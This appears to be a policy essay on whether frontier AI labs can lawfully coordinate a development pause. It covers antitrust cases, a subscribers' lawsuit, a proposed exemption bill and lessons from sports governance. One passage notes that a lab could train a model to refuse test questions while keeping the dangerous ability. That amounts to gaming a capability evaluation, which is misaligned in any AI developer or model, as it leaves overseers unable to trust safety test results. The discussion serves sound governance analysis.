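US antitrust risk depends heavily on how the labs arrange a pause. Felstead works through a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two researchers on AI governance. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers hear about it. They then stop work on similar models too, and everyone resumes once safeguards meet a set threshold. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which appear here from the lowest legal risk to the highest:

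| Version | Why a lab pauses | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders it to | None |
| Voluntary pause | It decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | It has promised an outside auditor to pause whenever any lab's model fails | Real, but the labs would have an argument for the rule of reason |
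| Pausing agreement | It has promised the other labs | Considerable, with a danger of outright condemnation |

The shared auditor helps because it is independent and applies fixed tests, which leaves the labs less room to bargain over each other's output. But one company's failed test still stops another company's work, and a court might treat the separate contracts as one agreement.

Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a pause is more likely to hold if the labs commit to it, notify each other, allow checks and punish anyone who breaks it. But each of these features also helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. The legally safest private option is for each lab to decide alone, which the five-lab example suggests will fail.

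### Whether labs can borrow the leagues' argument

Courts were willing to consider the NCAA's justifications for its rules because no college can play a football match alone. OpenAI, however, can train and sell a model without Anthropic's cooperation. Taken at face value, this difference removes the main reason for treating an agreement to pause more leniently than a cartel.

The labs could reply that they want to produce safety, and that no lab can do so alone because if one stops, another takes the lead. This argument has some merit, but customers pay for the model, and the labs can clearly supply models without a pause. American Needle is also a bad precedent for the labs. The football clubs needed each other to play, but the Court still asked whether they needed each other to sell caps.

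The Supreme Court has already rejected a similar appeal to safety. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". So even if a court judged an agreement between labs under the rule of reason, it might refuse to count fewer catastrophes as a benefit. Felstead thinks it may make sense to treat AI differently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never dealt with the labs. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years in court testing that argument.

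The labs have a better case for rules that leave them free to compete. A helmet rule doesn't reduce the number of hockey matches, and requiring every new model to pass the same safety tests need not reduce the number of models. A lab whose model passed quickly could release it quickly. Using the same tests would also make them more useful, because customers could compare the results. US law already helps to some extent, because courts apply the rule of reason to the work of organisations that develop technical standards.

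This suggests that labs should begin by agreeing on how to test models and be much more careful about agreeing on when to build them, though the inference rests on cases about sport and engineering. A standard so strict that nobody could meet it would look like an agreement to pause. Common tests might delay models by weeks or months, but they would not produce the slowdown of years that Lifland wants.

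### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down improving their models. They want triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement, and they hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

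This complaint draws largely on what the companies published, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Price-fixing cases usually depend on evidence of secret meetings. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as a proposal and the replies of Musk, Altman and Hassabis as acceptances. They also cite Amodei's remark that coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI need not wait for one. In addition, they allege that a working group of company representatives had been meeting since July, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026).

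The public statements look like weak evidence of a deal. Musk's comment that "Dario is right" doesn't commit him to delaying anything, and Altman's firmest promise was to let in outside evaluators. Courts have refused to treat companies as conspirators merely because they follow each other's behaviour. The alleged working group could matter more, depending on what its members discussed.

The plaintiffs also have difficulty showing harm. Their subscription prices didn't rise, so they argue that they are paying the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition, which they call a quality-adjusted overcharge. To measure that, a court would have to estimate how good the models would otherwise have been. The plaintiffs concede that the effect hasn't yet reached any product, because development takes months.

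As of early October, the four companies had not responded to the suit, and their responses were due in the middle of that month. The court had not yet certified a class, which would allow the plaintiffs to sue on behalf of other subscribers. The first case conference is on 23 December. Even if the plaintiffs lose, the case could discourage cooperation, because companies that may have to hand over records of their safety meetings have a reason to hold fewer meetings.

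The plaintiffs don't present themselves as opponents of AI safety. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private deals between profit-making companies control it (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs also say they don't object to the companies asking for regulation, or even for an exemption.

### The waiver and the bill

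Amodei wrote that the government need not take part in the labs' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI welcomed federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work.

Federal officials could grant a waiver promising not to sue the labs, but state attorneys general and subscribers could still sue. Protecting the labs from all of these suits would require an act of Congress.

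In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors for the House version. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also, at one stage, secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill.

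The Schiff–Banks bill would go well beyond conversations. It would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, development or release of AI if their only purpose was to reduce certain security risks. These risks include AI that substantially helps someone make biological or nuclear weapons, AI that weakens people's ability to control it, and AI that improves itself in ways that create such dangers. The last of these is close to the risk that worries Amodei. Before starting, the companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the scope of the restriction.

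The bill would still let anyone sue the companies, which would then have to prove at trial, as their defence, that they had acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to make security risks worse overall.

*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports such a law so that fear of antitrust liability doesn't deter legitimate cooperation. But the safeguards have gaps. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department but wouldn't need its approval. The public would have no right to see the notice, and the bill sets no limit on how long an agreement may last.

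Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, describes a tighter arrangement that builds on an existing law on research ventures. The law already guarantees that courts will judge these ventures under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual losses, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress could extend it to restrictions with a demonstrable link to a safety risk, through a process that is transparent, temporary and open to review. This would be closer to what the European court now expects of sports federations.

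### The case against an exemption

The companies asking for permission to compete less would also profit from doing so. A pause would let the leading labs spend less on computing while keeping their customers, and a smaller rival might never catch up. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Daniel Hanley, who co-wrote the comparison of antitrust with sport, called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), written with Arnav Rao. The Trump administration took a similar view, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* ("moat" is business slang for whatever keeps competitors out).

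Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests can be consistent, since a lab that fears the race might accept either one as a way to get out of it. His suspicion would be more persuasive if the labs wanted the exemption but opposed the regulation.

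In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the enforcement agencies would help, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The Chamber chose the experts and published their answers without names or a count, so the answers are better read as a collection of arguments than as a poll.

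Several of the arguments are good. One expert recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that once courts accept safety as an excuse for less competition, companies will ask them to accept other social goals too. A third argued that major developers had already shown that they lack the incentive to protect the public, and wanted regulation in advance instead. This fits the earlier finding that labs' interests can differ from everyone else's. An exemption that let labs agree on a pause would also let them choose one that was too short to keep the public safe or that mainly hurt their rivals.

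Guidance would be easier to issue and to correct. The Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against withdrawing them. The agencies have since opened an inquiry into possible new ones. Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which gives the department's view of the plan. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks existing options like these leave more room for safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

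He may well be right about joint testing and sharing incident reports. But guidance, the remedy most of the Chamber's experts preferred, would help least with a pause, which carries the most legal risk. Guidance could persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, but it couldn't overrule the engineers' case or stop subscribers from suing.

### A law that orders the pause

Sports bodies mostly wrote their own rules and defended them in court afterwards. AI labs have good reason to want a law in place before they act. If Congress required every frontier lab to stop when a model crossed a defined danger threshold, labs could stop without promising their rivals anything, so there would be no agreement for a plaintiff to attack. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution. Unlike guidance, such a law would protect the labs from private plaintiffs and the states as well as from federal agencies.

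A statute would also address much of the cartel objection, because elected officials would decide how much competition to give up. The labs could still lobby for thresholds that suit them and burden newcomers, but their critics could take part in the same process.

Some legal risk would remain. If the law required a three-month pause and the labs privately agreed on six, the extra three months would be an ordinary agreement between competitors. One of the Chamber's experts also warned that new technology could make an exemption written by Congress obsolete. A danger threshold could become just as outdated.

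The larger obstacle is political. Trump rejected calls for AI regulation in September, and Felstead had already judged a statute the least likely near-term solution. Opponents of an exemption often say that governments, not companies, should set the limits, but as long as Congress sets none, labs without an exemption can keep racing and can't be sure that an agreement to stop would be lawful.

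## Binding every competitor who matters

Even a lawful agreement does little good if a strong competitor stays outside it. Sports bodies can usually prevent this because they control entry to the contest everyone wants to win. A hockey player who refuses to wear a compulsory helmet can't play in the league, and he is unlikely to find another league that pays as well.

### Why clubs and athletes accept the rules

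Santo and Mildner describe in *League cooperation necessary for fair play* how, without a common authority, early British football and American college football teams often played under "house rules" chosen by the host, which sometimes led to chaos and violence. Leagues supplied common rules and a schedule. Once a club's opponents had joined a league, the club had to join too, on the league's terms.

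Leagues have also used this power against rival leagues. After William Radovich left the National Football League to play for a competitor, the league blacklisted him. He sued, and in 1957 the Supreme Court held that football did not share baseball's exemption from antitrust law. A league that can shut out a player for ignoring a safety rule can also shut him out for working elsewhere, so courts have reason to watch how it uses that power.

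The World Anti-Doping Agency runs no competitions, so it has to rely on organisations that do. Geng (2026), in *No Monopoly in the Pool*, quotes a US judge's observation that the agency "has no enforcement mechanism" of its own. Its Code reaches athletes mainly through private agreements, as Stanford Law School's *Analyzing Doping, Enhanced Sport, and Enterprise Responsibility* explains. The chain has three links:

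1. An international federation accepts the Code and writes it into its own rules. If it refuses, its sport can lose its place in the Olympic Games.
2. National federations follow those rules as a condition of membership. Without membership, their athletes can't enter the federation's championships.
3. Athletes accept the rules when they enter a federation's event. They are then responsible for any banned substance in their bodies, even if they didn't mean to take it. A serious first offence can bring a four-year ban.

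The Code is a private document, so governments don't sign it. Instead, they joined a UNESCO treaty that requires them to bring their laws and policies into line with the Code. The Olympic movement gave them a reason to join by tying the right to host the Games to the treaty. So everyone in the chain, from a sprinter to a government, accepts the Code to get something they want.

The pressure to adopt the World Anti-Doping Code is much weaker on those who don't need the Olympics. The big North American leagues have never signed it. They negotiate their own drug rules with players' unions, and they can do this because their most valuable prizes are their own championships.

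### Leagues that broke away

The National Hockey League (NHL) lost much of its control over players when the World Hockey Association began play in 1972. NHL contracts had tied each player to his club for life, but by the new league's first season 67 players had left, including Bobby Hull, who signed for ten years and $2.7 million. The NHL tried to stop them in court, but that November a federal judge in Philadelphia freed the players.

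Competition for players and cities hurt both the NHL and the rival World Hockey Association (WHA), and several clubs folded. In 1979 the NHL's owners rejected a merger deal by one vote, then accepted it after Canadian beer drinkers boycotted Molson, which owned the Montreal club. Four of the WHA's six remaining teams joined the NHL, and the WHA closed.

The NHL introduced its helmet rule in the same year. Nothing suggests that the league had waited for its rival to disappear, but the timing helped because a player who hated helmets could no longer threaten to leave for another major league in North America.

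The European Super League collapsed much faster. In April 2021 twelve rich football clubs announced a competition with permanent places for its founders. UEFA threatened to exclude the clubs from its tournaments and their players from national teams. Supporters protested outside the grounds, and all six English clubs withdrew within about two days. They had expected to keep playing in their domestic leagues, so they were much easier to threaten than a group that needed nothing from the existing authorities. UEFA would now have to make such threats more carefully because of the European court's 2023 judgment on the Super League.

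LIV Golf lasted longer because Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund paid for it. The league launched in 2022 and drew many stars from the PGA Tour, the main American circuit. The fund spent more than $5 billion before announcing in 2026 that it would stop, according to CBS News' *LIV Golf shutting down after debtors bail and players head for exits*. LIV filed for bankruptcy in September. An investor offered $300 million for a cheaper version, but Jon Rahm and other leading players weren't interested, and on 5 November the league said it would close.

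The established tours now have to decide whom to take back. Players who joined the Saudi-funded LIV tour were supposed never to return to the PGA Tour, according to ABC News' *LIV players returning to PGA Tour has been a trickle* (2026). But the PGA Tour readmitted Brooks Koepka for 2026. He had to give $5 million to charity and forfeit five years of potential equity in the tour, according to theScore's *Koepka reinstated as TOUR opens Returning Member Program*. Other players must wait a year after their last LIV event.

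The European tour offered places to several former LIV stars who could help its weaker tournaments. ABC News' *LIV players offered a European tour lifeline* (2026) reports that about two dozen other LIV players, including ten who had won on the PGA Tour, were not on its list. The players who most damaged the old tours by leaving are also the ones the tours most want back. A governing body therefore finds it hard to make an example of the strongest competitors who stay outside a common rule.

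LIV's players left for money, not because they objected to a safety rule, so the comparison with AI is loose. Even so, the league operated for about four years without covering its costs. An AI lab backed by a rich government could hold out for at least as long. A safety agreement that depends on a holdout running out of money might take effect too late.

### An event that permits doping

Part of the appeal of the Enhanced Games is that athletes may take many of the drugs that the World Anti-Doping Code bans. The organisers say that doctors supervise the athletes. The event offers $250,000 for a win and a $1 million bonus for beating a world record. It doesn't depend on a place in the Olympics, so the World Anti-Doping Agency's chain of contracts doesn't bind it.

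World Aquatics (2025), the swimming federation, responded with a bylaw before the Enhanced Games took place. Anyone who takes part in, supports or endorses an event like the Games can lose the right to compete, coach or hold office at the federation's own events. World Aquatics said it would decide each case separately, although Geng calls the penalty a lifetime ban. The bylaw also covers swimmers who enter without taking drugs. Aron D'Souza, who founded the Games, replied that the ban was "about protecting a monopoly", according to the BBC's *World Aquatics to ban anyone from Enhanced Games*.

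In August 2025 the organisers sued World Aquatics, USA Swimming and the World Anti-Doping Agency for $800 million under antitrust law. A federal judge in New York dismissed the case on 17 November. He found that the bylaw governed only World Aquatics' own events, and that World Aquatics did not run every elite swimming competition. USA Swimming had not adopted a similar ban for its own meets. The judge thought the agency's calls to condemn the event were better evidence of its "relative powerlessness" than of a conspiracy. He allowed the organisers to try again, but they missed the deadline.

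World Aquatics had done less well against an earlier group of swimmers, who said it had blocked them from joining a rival league. An appeals court revived their claims in 2024, and World Aquatics later settled, according to the swimmers' law firm, Winston (2025). Together, the cases suggest that a federation is safest in court when it bars people from its own events but doesn't interfere with other organisers, which also means that barred athletes can compete elsewhere.

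The Games took place in Las Vegas on 24 May 2026. The organisers said that 38 of the 42 athletes had doped over about eight weeks (Muller, 2026, *Enhanced Games*). They had predicted several world records, but only the Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev beat one. He swam the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds faster than the official record, wearing a type of suit that federations also ban. He had won no medals in four Olympics but earned $1.25 million that night.

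Three athletes who said they were clean won events, according to Front Office Sports' *Clean Athletes Stole the Show at the Enhanced Games* (2026). If the organisers are right that only four athletes had not doped, three of the four won. These wins don't show that the drugs failed to help, because the fields were small and uneven. Fred Kerley won the men's 100 metres in 9.97 seconds, which would have put him last in the Olympic final in Paris.

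The event was a poor business by itself. The company behind it lost $61.9 million in the second quarter on revenue of $17.7 million, though that loss included other costs, such as going public. It had secured $32 million from ten sponsors. The company was worth $1.2 billion when it listed on the stock market in May, but by August its shares had fallen almost 84% for the year (Front Office Sports, *Enhanced Games Parent Company Posts $62M Loss After Debut Event*, 2026).

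The company also sells supplements and many of the drugs its athletes take, so it can treat the Games partly as advertising. The prize money has attracted interest from inside the sport. Hunter Armstrong, one of the clean winners, said that eight US national team swimmers, some of them Olympic champions, had asked him how to enter the next edition (Stewart, 2026, *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games, Getting Paid*). Asking didn't commit them to entering, though, and Armstrong has an interest in making the event sound popular.

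So far, official competition has kept most of its appeal. Swimmers still want Olympic medals, and Gkolomeev's time won't enter the record books. The value of what AI labs sell depends much less on official recognition. A model that finds new drugs or writes good software is just as useful to a customer even if its developer ignored a safety agreement. A league of AI labs could therefore expel a member without taking away much that the member wants.

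### What could control entry for AI

To bind AI labs, a governing body would need to control something they can't easily get elsewhere. Computing power is the most promising candidate. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, and very few companies can design or make them. Governments can restrict exports of these chips, and cloud companies can refuse to rent them out.

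The United States already uses this power against Chinese labs. They could previously avoid its export controls by renting chips in data centres outside China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month.

This rule could slow a hold-out down, but it gives the lab no reason to join an agreement. A Chinese lab that met every American safety standard would still be restricted because it is Chinese. Under anti-doping rules, by contrast, an athlete who accepts the rules may compete. The US government could copy that by granting licences to labs that accept inspections and common tests, wherever they are based. But the controls also exist to protect American military and economic advantages, so officials may not want to trade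 them for safety promises.

Chip controls also weaken over time, because developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability as methods improve. A hold-out with limited chips may stay behind the leaders but still build, in a year or two, a system that would worry everyone today.

Governments could also bind labs by making access to large markets conditional on following the rules. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models there, even if they are based elsewhere. Few commercial labs would willingly give up Europe or the United States. But a lab can use its best model for its own research without selling it to anyone. Since labs now use models to help build the next ones, this internal use may be the most important part of the race.

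A government could also decide which models a lab may release. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October article in Lawfare called the government's wider approach a licensing system in practice, even though an executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

The episode showed that the government can take a leading American model off the market. A sports league can similarly suspend a player, but players can read the rules beforehand and usually appeal. If labs can't tell what will lead to an order, they can't adjust their behaviour to avoid one, and each may suspect that officials are favouring a rival.

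Withdrawing a model also comes late, after the developer has trained it and may have used it for months. Restricting release doesn't necessarily stop the developer from training the next model, whereas control over chips can affect a lab before training begins. Chips therefore look like the best basis for a rule about pacing, and release permission fits a rule about safety tests. These are inferences, since no government has yet used either power to enforce a common agreement among labs.

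### Which hold-outs matter

How many competitors an agreement has to include depends on what it requires of them. A two-week safety test would use up little of the American lead over Chinese models, so American labs could adopt one without waiting for China. A two-year pause without China would let Chinese labs overtake them. In Schelling's terms, k, the smallest group that gains by cooperating even if no one else does, is larger for the pause.

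Anthropic has raised the same worry, warning that a slowdown in which the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe," as Felstead reports. This is a fair objection to a long pause by American companies alone, but a weaker one to a short pause or to rules that cause little delay.

Chinese labs may also be less determined to race than American politicians assume. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence." They think the United States should work on safety, alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race. They warn that a race could end with the other side ahead, with a war, or with AI that nobody controls.

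If they are right, the chip rule slows Chinese labs but may also convince Chinese leaders that they are in a race and must build their own supply of chips. Offering chips in return for verified restraint would reduce that problem, though it would also strengthen the labs that received them. How much to offer depends on China's intentions, which outsiders can only partly judge.

Open-weight developers are difficult to bind once they release a model, because they publish its weights and anyone with suitable hardware can run and change it. The US government could order Anthropic to withdraw its models because customers reached them through services that Anthropic controlled. An open-weight developer can't take back weights that people have downloaded, so a rule for these developers has to apply before publication, or when they seek the chips for training.

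Sports leagues can handle newcomers more easily than the AI industry can, because a new hockey team has to ask the league for a place and the league can set conditions. A new AI lab needs money, staff and computing power, but not permission from existing labs. For now, the high cost of training keeps the number of serious newcomers small.

A pause could increase the number of competitors. Researchers who disagree with it may leave for a lab that hasn't joined or start a new company, just as hockey players left for the new league. People who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, so an influential newcomer can emerge quickly. An agreement among today's five or so American labs would therefore need a way to cover new ones. A condition attached to large purchases of computing power would do that without naming any company.

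### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Labs can also try to bind each other without a gatekeeper. In a June 2026 essay that Felstead discusses, Anthropic offered to slow down if its rivals verifiably did so too.

According to Felstead, Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and each verify that the others had stopped. The labs would also need to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. Anthropic thought that a pause by one lab alone "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, asked all labs to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused.

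Anthropic's statement is still far from a contract. It describes what the company expects to do, and it doesn't identify which developers count as "at or near the frontier". The company has not had to act on it, because the means of verification don't exist yet. Even if every lab made the same promise, they could all keep racing without breaking it, because each would be waiting for the others. They would need a common starting date, like the one hockey had for its helmet rule.

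The wording would also affect what happens after the pause starts. In the earlier five-lab example, each lab gets 5 if all five hold back. Suppose each promises to pause as long as at least two others do. If one lab then resumes, the other four keep their promises and stay paused. They get 3 each, and the lab that cheated gets 8, which is more than it would have got by holding back.

Now suppose that each lab promises to pause only if all four others do. If one lab resumes racing, the others soon follow and its payoff falls to 0. This stricter promise discourages cheating as long as the others can detect it quickly. But if one lab refuses to join, nobody pauses. A strict condition therefore suits a group that already includes every serious competitor, while a looser one is better if the group expects a hold-out.

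Promises with different conditions can produce a worse result. Suppose five labs have paused and lab E resumes. The other four have each said how many other labs they need:

| Lab | Other labs it needs | Other labs still pausing when it decides | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | Resumes |
| B | 3 | 2 | Resumes |
| C | 2 | 1 | Resumes |
| D | 1 | 0 | Resumes |

When E leaves, the whole pause ends, even though the other four labs would have been better off continuing it. If lab A had required only three other labs to take part, it would have stayed, and so would B, C and D. Labs should therefore compare their conditions before a pause begins, although doing so would create some of the antitrust risk that Felstead describes.

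Some safety policies let a lab relax its requirements in response to a competitor, which is the opposite of promising to pause. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

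Such a clause is understandable, because a lab gains little by keeping a burdensome safeguard if a rival has already made the same danger available to everyone. But the clause gives the least careful developer more influence, because a single release can give several labs a reason to relax their safeguards, and each lab that does so may give the next another reason. Players in the experiment with 172 pairs similarly tended to copy a rival's unsafe move.

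When a cyclist is caught using EPO, the sport's federation bans that cyclist rather than letting clean rivals use it too. AI labs have no such federation, so they keep the right to relax their own safety limits if a rival exceeds them. They could make that right less dangerous by letting an outside body decide whether the rival has really done so, and by waiting a fixed period before relaxing their limits. The wait would give the other labs time to press the rival to reverse course, and a mistaken report would be less likely to restart the race.

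## Writing the rule and phasing it in

Labs that promise to slow down together still have to agree on exactly what they are limiting. Hockey's helmet rule was easy to check, because anyone in the arena can see whether a player is wearing one. Drug bans and spending limits are harder to check, because a drug is hidden in an athlete's body and a club can often relabel its spending.

Players have found ways around even the visible rules. In 2013 the NHL added a two-minute penalty for any player who took off his own helmet before a fight. The NHL reported that in that preseason, Krys Barch of New Jersey and Brett Gallant of the New York Islanders took off each other's helmets and then fought. The league's salary cap had a bigger gap. The pay of a player on long-term injured reserve didn't count toward the cap, so a team could spend that money on someone else and bring the injured player back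 for the playoffs. The NHL's new labour agreement closes the gap by applying the cap in the playoffs too.

Some sports limit a feature they can measure instead of the advantage that worries them. Stanford Law School gives the example of running shoes. In 2020, World Athletics set rules for them that covered the thickness of the sole. Thickness alone doesn't make a shoe fast, but an official can check it with a ruler. Rules for AI would probably also need to limit measurable features, because nobody can measure danger directly.

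### How WADA decides what to ban

WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets three criteria for banning a substance or method:

1. It improves sporting performance, or could.
2. It is an actual or potential risk to the athlete's health.
3. Its use violates the "spirit of sport", which the Code describes through values such as honesty, fair play, and fun and joy.

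WADA can ban anything that meets two of the three criteria. It also bans substances that can hide the use of other banned substances. Hard training improves performance and injures people, so it seems to meet the first two criteria, yet nobody wants to ban it. Meeting the criteria therefore only makes something eligible for a ban, and WADA decides whether to ban it. Athletes can't challenge that decision by arguing, for example, that a banned drug is harmless.

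These criteria would transfer badly to AI. Almost any advance that makes a model more capable also adds some risk, so a governing body with WADA's discretion could ban nearly anything, and labs probably wouldn't accept that without a right of appeal. WADA's procedure looks more useful. WADA updates its list at least once a year, and changes normally take effect three months after publication. It can also put a substance on a monitoring list, which means anti-doping laboratories report how often they find it but athletes can use it without breaking a rule. An AI body could monitor a new training method in the same way before deciding whether to restrict it. It would need to act faster than WADA, though, because a lab's lead over its nearest rival can be as short as three months.

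### Strict liability

Under strict liability, an athlete is responsible for any banned substance in his body, whatever he intended. His degree of fault affects the penalty, but not whether he broke the rule. Without this rule, every athlete who failed a test could blame a supplement or a doctor, and WADA would rarely be able to prove him wrong.

This can be harsh on the innocent. The American runner Shelby Houlihan received a four-year ban after testing positive for the steroid nandrolone, which she said might have come from a pork burrito. In East Germany, doctors and coaches gave athletes a steroid without telling them what it was. For such reasons, the Stanford essay proposes that teams, promoters and federations carry more of the responsibility, since they often create the pressure to dope.

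A lab chooses how to train a model and when to stop, so it has less excuse than an athlete whose doctor misled him. Under strict liability, a lab would be responsible for what its model can do, and nobody would have to prove what its managers knew.

But labs run many of the tests on their own models, whereas athletes don't collect and analyse their own samples. If a lab broke the rule by discovering a dangerous ability, it would have a reason not to look. A better rule would make the lab strictly liable for failing to test, or for carrying on after a bad result. This proposal is an inference from how anti-doping works, and no AI regulator seems to have tried it.

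### Four things an AI rule could limit

**Training compute**, the number of calculations a lab performs to train a model, gives the clearest line. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ operations, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. A lab running 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach that threshold in about 29 days.

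A lab could stay under such a limit by splitting its training into two runs and starting the second from the first one's weights. A good rule would count the two runs together. It is harder to deal with a lab that uses an older, larger model to write the training material for a smaller one. Methods also improve, so a fixed limit would allow more capable models each year.

**Dangerous capabilities.** A rule could instead apply to any model that, say, gives substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. This is much closer to what people fear, but the threshold is unclear. Honest testers may disagree about what counts as substantial, and a model may do better with more time or better tools. A lab could also teach a model to refuse the kinds of question in the test while leaving the ability in place. Nobody can be sure whether a model crosses the threshold until the lab has trained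 it.

**Internal use.** Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones is a limit on internal use. It targets the part of the race that may matter most, but outsiders can't see that part, and it is hard to define what counts as improving a future model. Writing the next model's training code clearly counts, but fixing the software that researchers use to share their results might not. A lab could also get around the limit by calling the work testing, or by giving it to a slightly weaker version of the same model.

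**Required safety practices** include letting in outside evaluators, testing every model before release and protecting its weights from theft. Checking whether a lab has done these things is fairly easy, and agreeing on them carries less antitrust risk than agreeing to pause. These practices are also the easiest to meet in form only. A lab could admit evaluators but keep them out of the meetings, or run the required tests after it has already decided to release.

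None of the four works well alone, so it seems sensible to combine them. The rule could require a lab to have a model tested if training it used more than a certain amount of compute, and the results could then determine how the lab may use or release it. The compute threshold would only determine which models get tested. Testing a harmless model would take some of the lab's time, but that is a much smaller mistake than banning it. A small but dangerous model could still fall below the threshold and go untested.

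### How hockey got its helmet rule

Hockey took decades to adopt a rule about helmets, a simple piece of equipment. In December 1933 Eddie Shore of Boston hit Ace Bailey of Toronto, who nearly died. Most of the Boston team then wore a new type of helmet for a game against Ottawa, but afterwards nearly all except Shore stopped wearing it.

On 13 January 1968 Bill Masterton of the Minnesota North Stars had just passed the puck when two Oakland players ran into him. He fell backwards and hit his bare head on the ice. He died two days later, aged 29, and is still the only NHL player to have died directly from an injury in a game. A Toronto Star investigation in 2011 concluded that he had been playing with an untreated concussion, so a helmet might not have saved him. His death started an argument about whether to make helmets compulsory, and by 1971 the league had voted down a helmet rule three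 times.

Abramson's *Hockey No Game for Sissies*, a magazine article from that year, shows how little had changed. It reported that about 20 players other than goalies wore helmets. Clarence Campbell, the league's president, thought helmets would come in time but didn't want to force them on the teams, partly because they were uncomfortable and limited players' peripheral vision. Even Teddy Green, who had come back after three brain operations, said he would like to get rid of his helmet. Alan Eagleson, the head of the players' union, wanted helmets to be compulsory so that "nobody would be at a disadvantage", and he expected most players to accept the rule.

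Goalies had meanwhile taken up face masks without a rule. Jacques Plante wore one in a game about 11 years before the article, and other goalies laughed at him. By 1971 only one goalie in the league still played without one. A goalie faces hard shots every night, so he gains from a mask whatever other goalies do. This fits Schelling's analysis, in which people need a rule when their private gain from a precaution is too small or depends on what others do.

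In August 1979 Eagleson and John Ziegler, Campbell's successor, announced that helmets would become compulsory. The rule applied to anyone who signed his first professional contract after 1 June 1979. Anyone who had signed earlier could still play without a helmet if he signed a waiver promising not to hold the league responsible for a head injury. This was a grandfather clause, which exempts those already active when a rule begins. By then about 70% of players already wore helmets.

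The league's list of players who opted out ran to three pages. *A No-Bucket List* (Hockey Blog in Canada, 2015) counts 37 names from the New York Islanders, 29 from Minnesota (Masterton's old team) and two from Quebec. Many probably just wanted to keep the option of playing without a helmet. Wayne Gretzky signed even though he always wore one, and several goalies signed too, as the post notes.

Craig MacTavish, the only bareheaded player left by 1993–94, wasn't on the list. According to *Helmet Holdouts* (Barry, 2019), he wore a helmet for his first five seasons, in Boston, and took it off after moving to Edmonton. So the clause let players who already wore helmets stop, as well as letting bareheaded players continue without them. MacTavish retired after the 1996–97 season. When a reporter asked whether others should follow his example, he said, "I hope not, for their sake" (The Spokesman-Review's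 *Mactavish Quits With Head Intact*).

In 1992 the owners suspended the league's rule and made helmets optional for everyone, hoping that television viewers would recognise the stars more easily. The Hockey News' *The NHL's five most memorable gimmicks from the 1990s* reports that only one player, Greg Smyth of Calgary, took up the option in regular play. He told Barry (2018), in *Greg Smyth Was One of Hockey’s Last Helmetless Players*, that he had tried it for ten games, though other accounts give fewer. Brett Hull played the 1993 All-Star Game without a helmet but thought it too dangerous to do so in an ordinary match. The league brought the rule back after two seasons.

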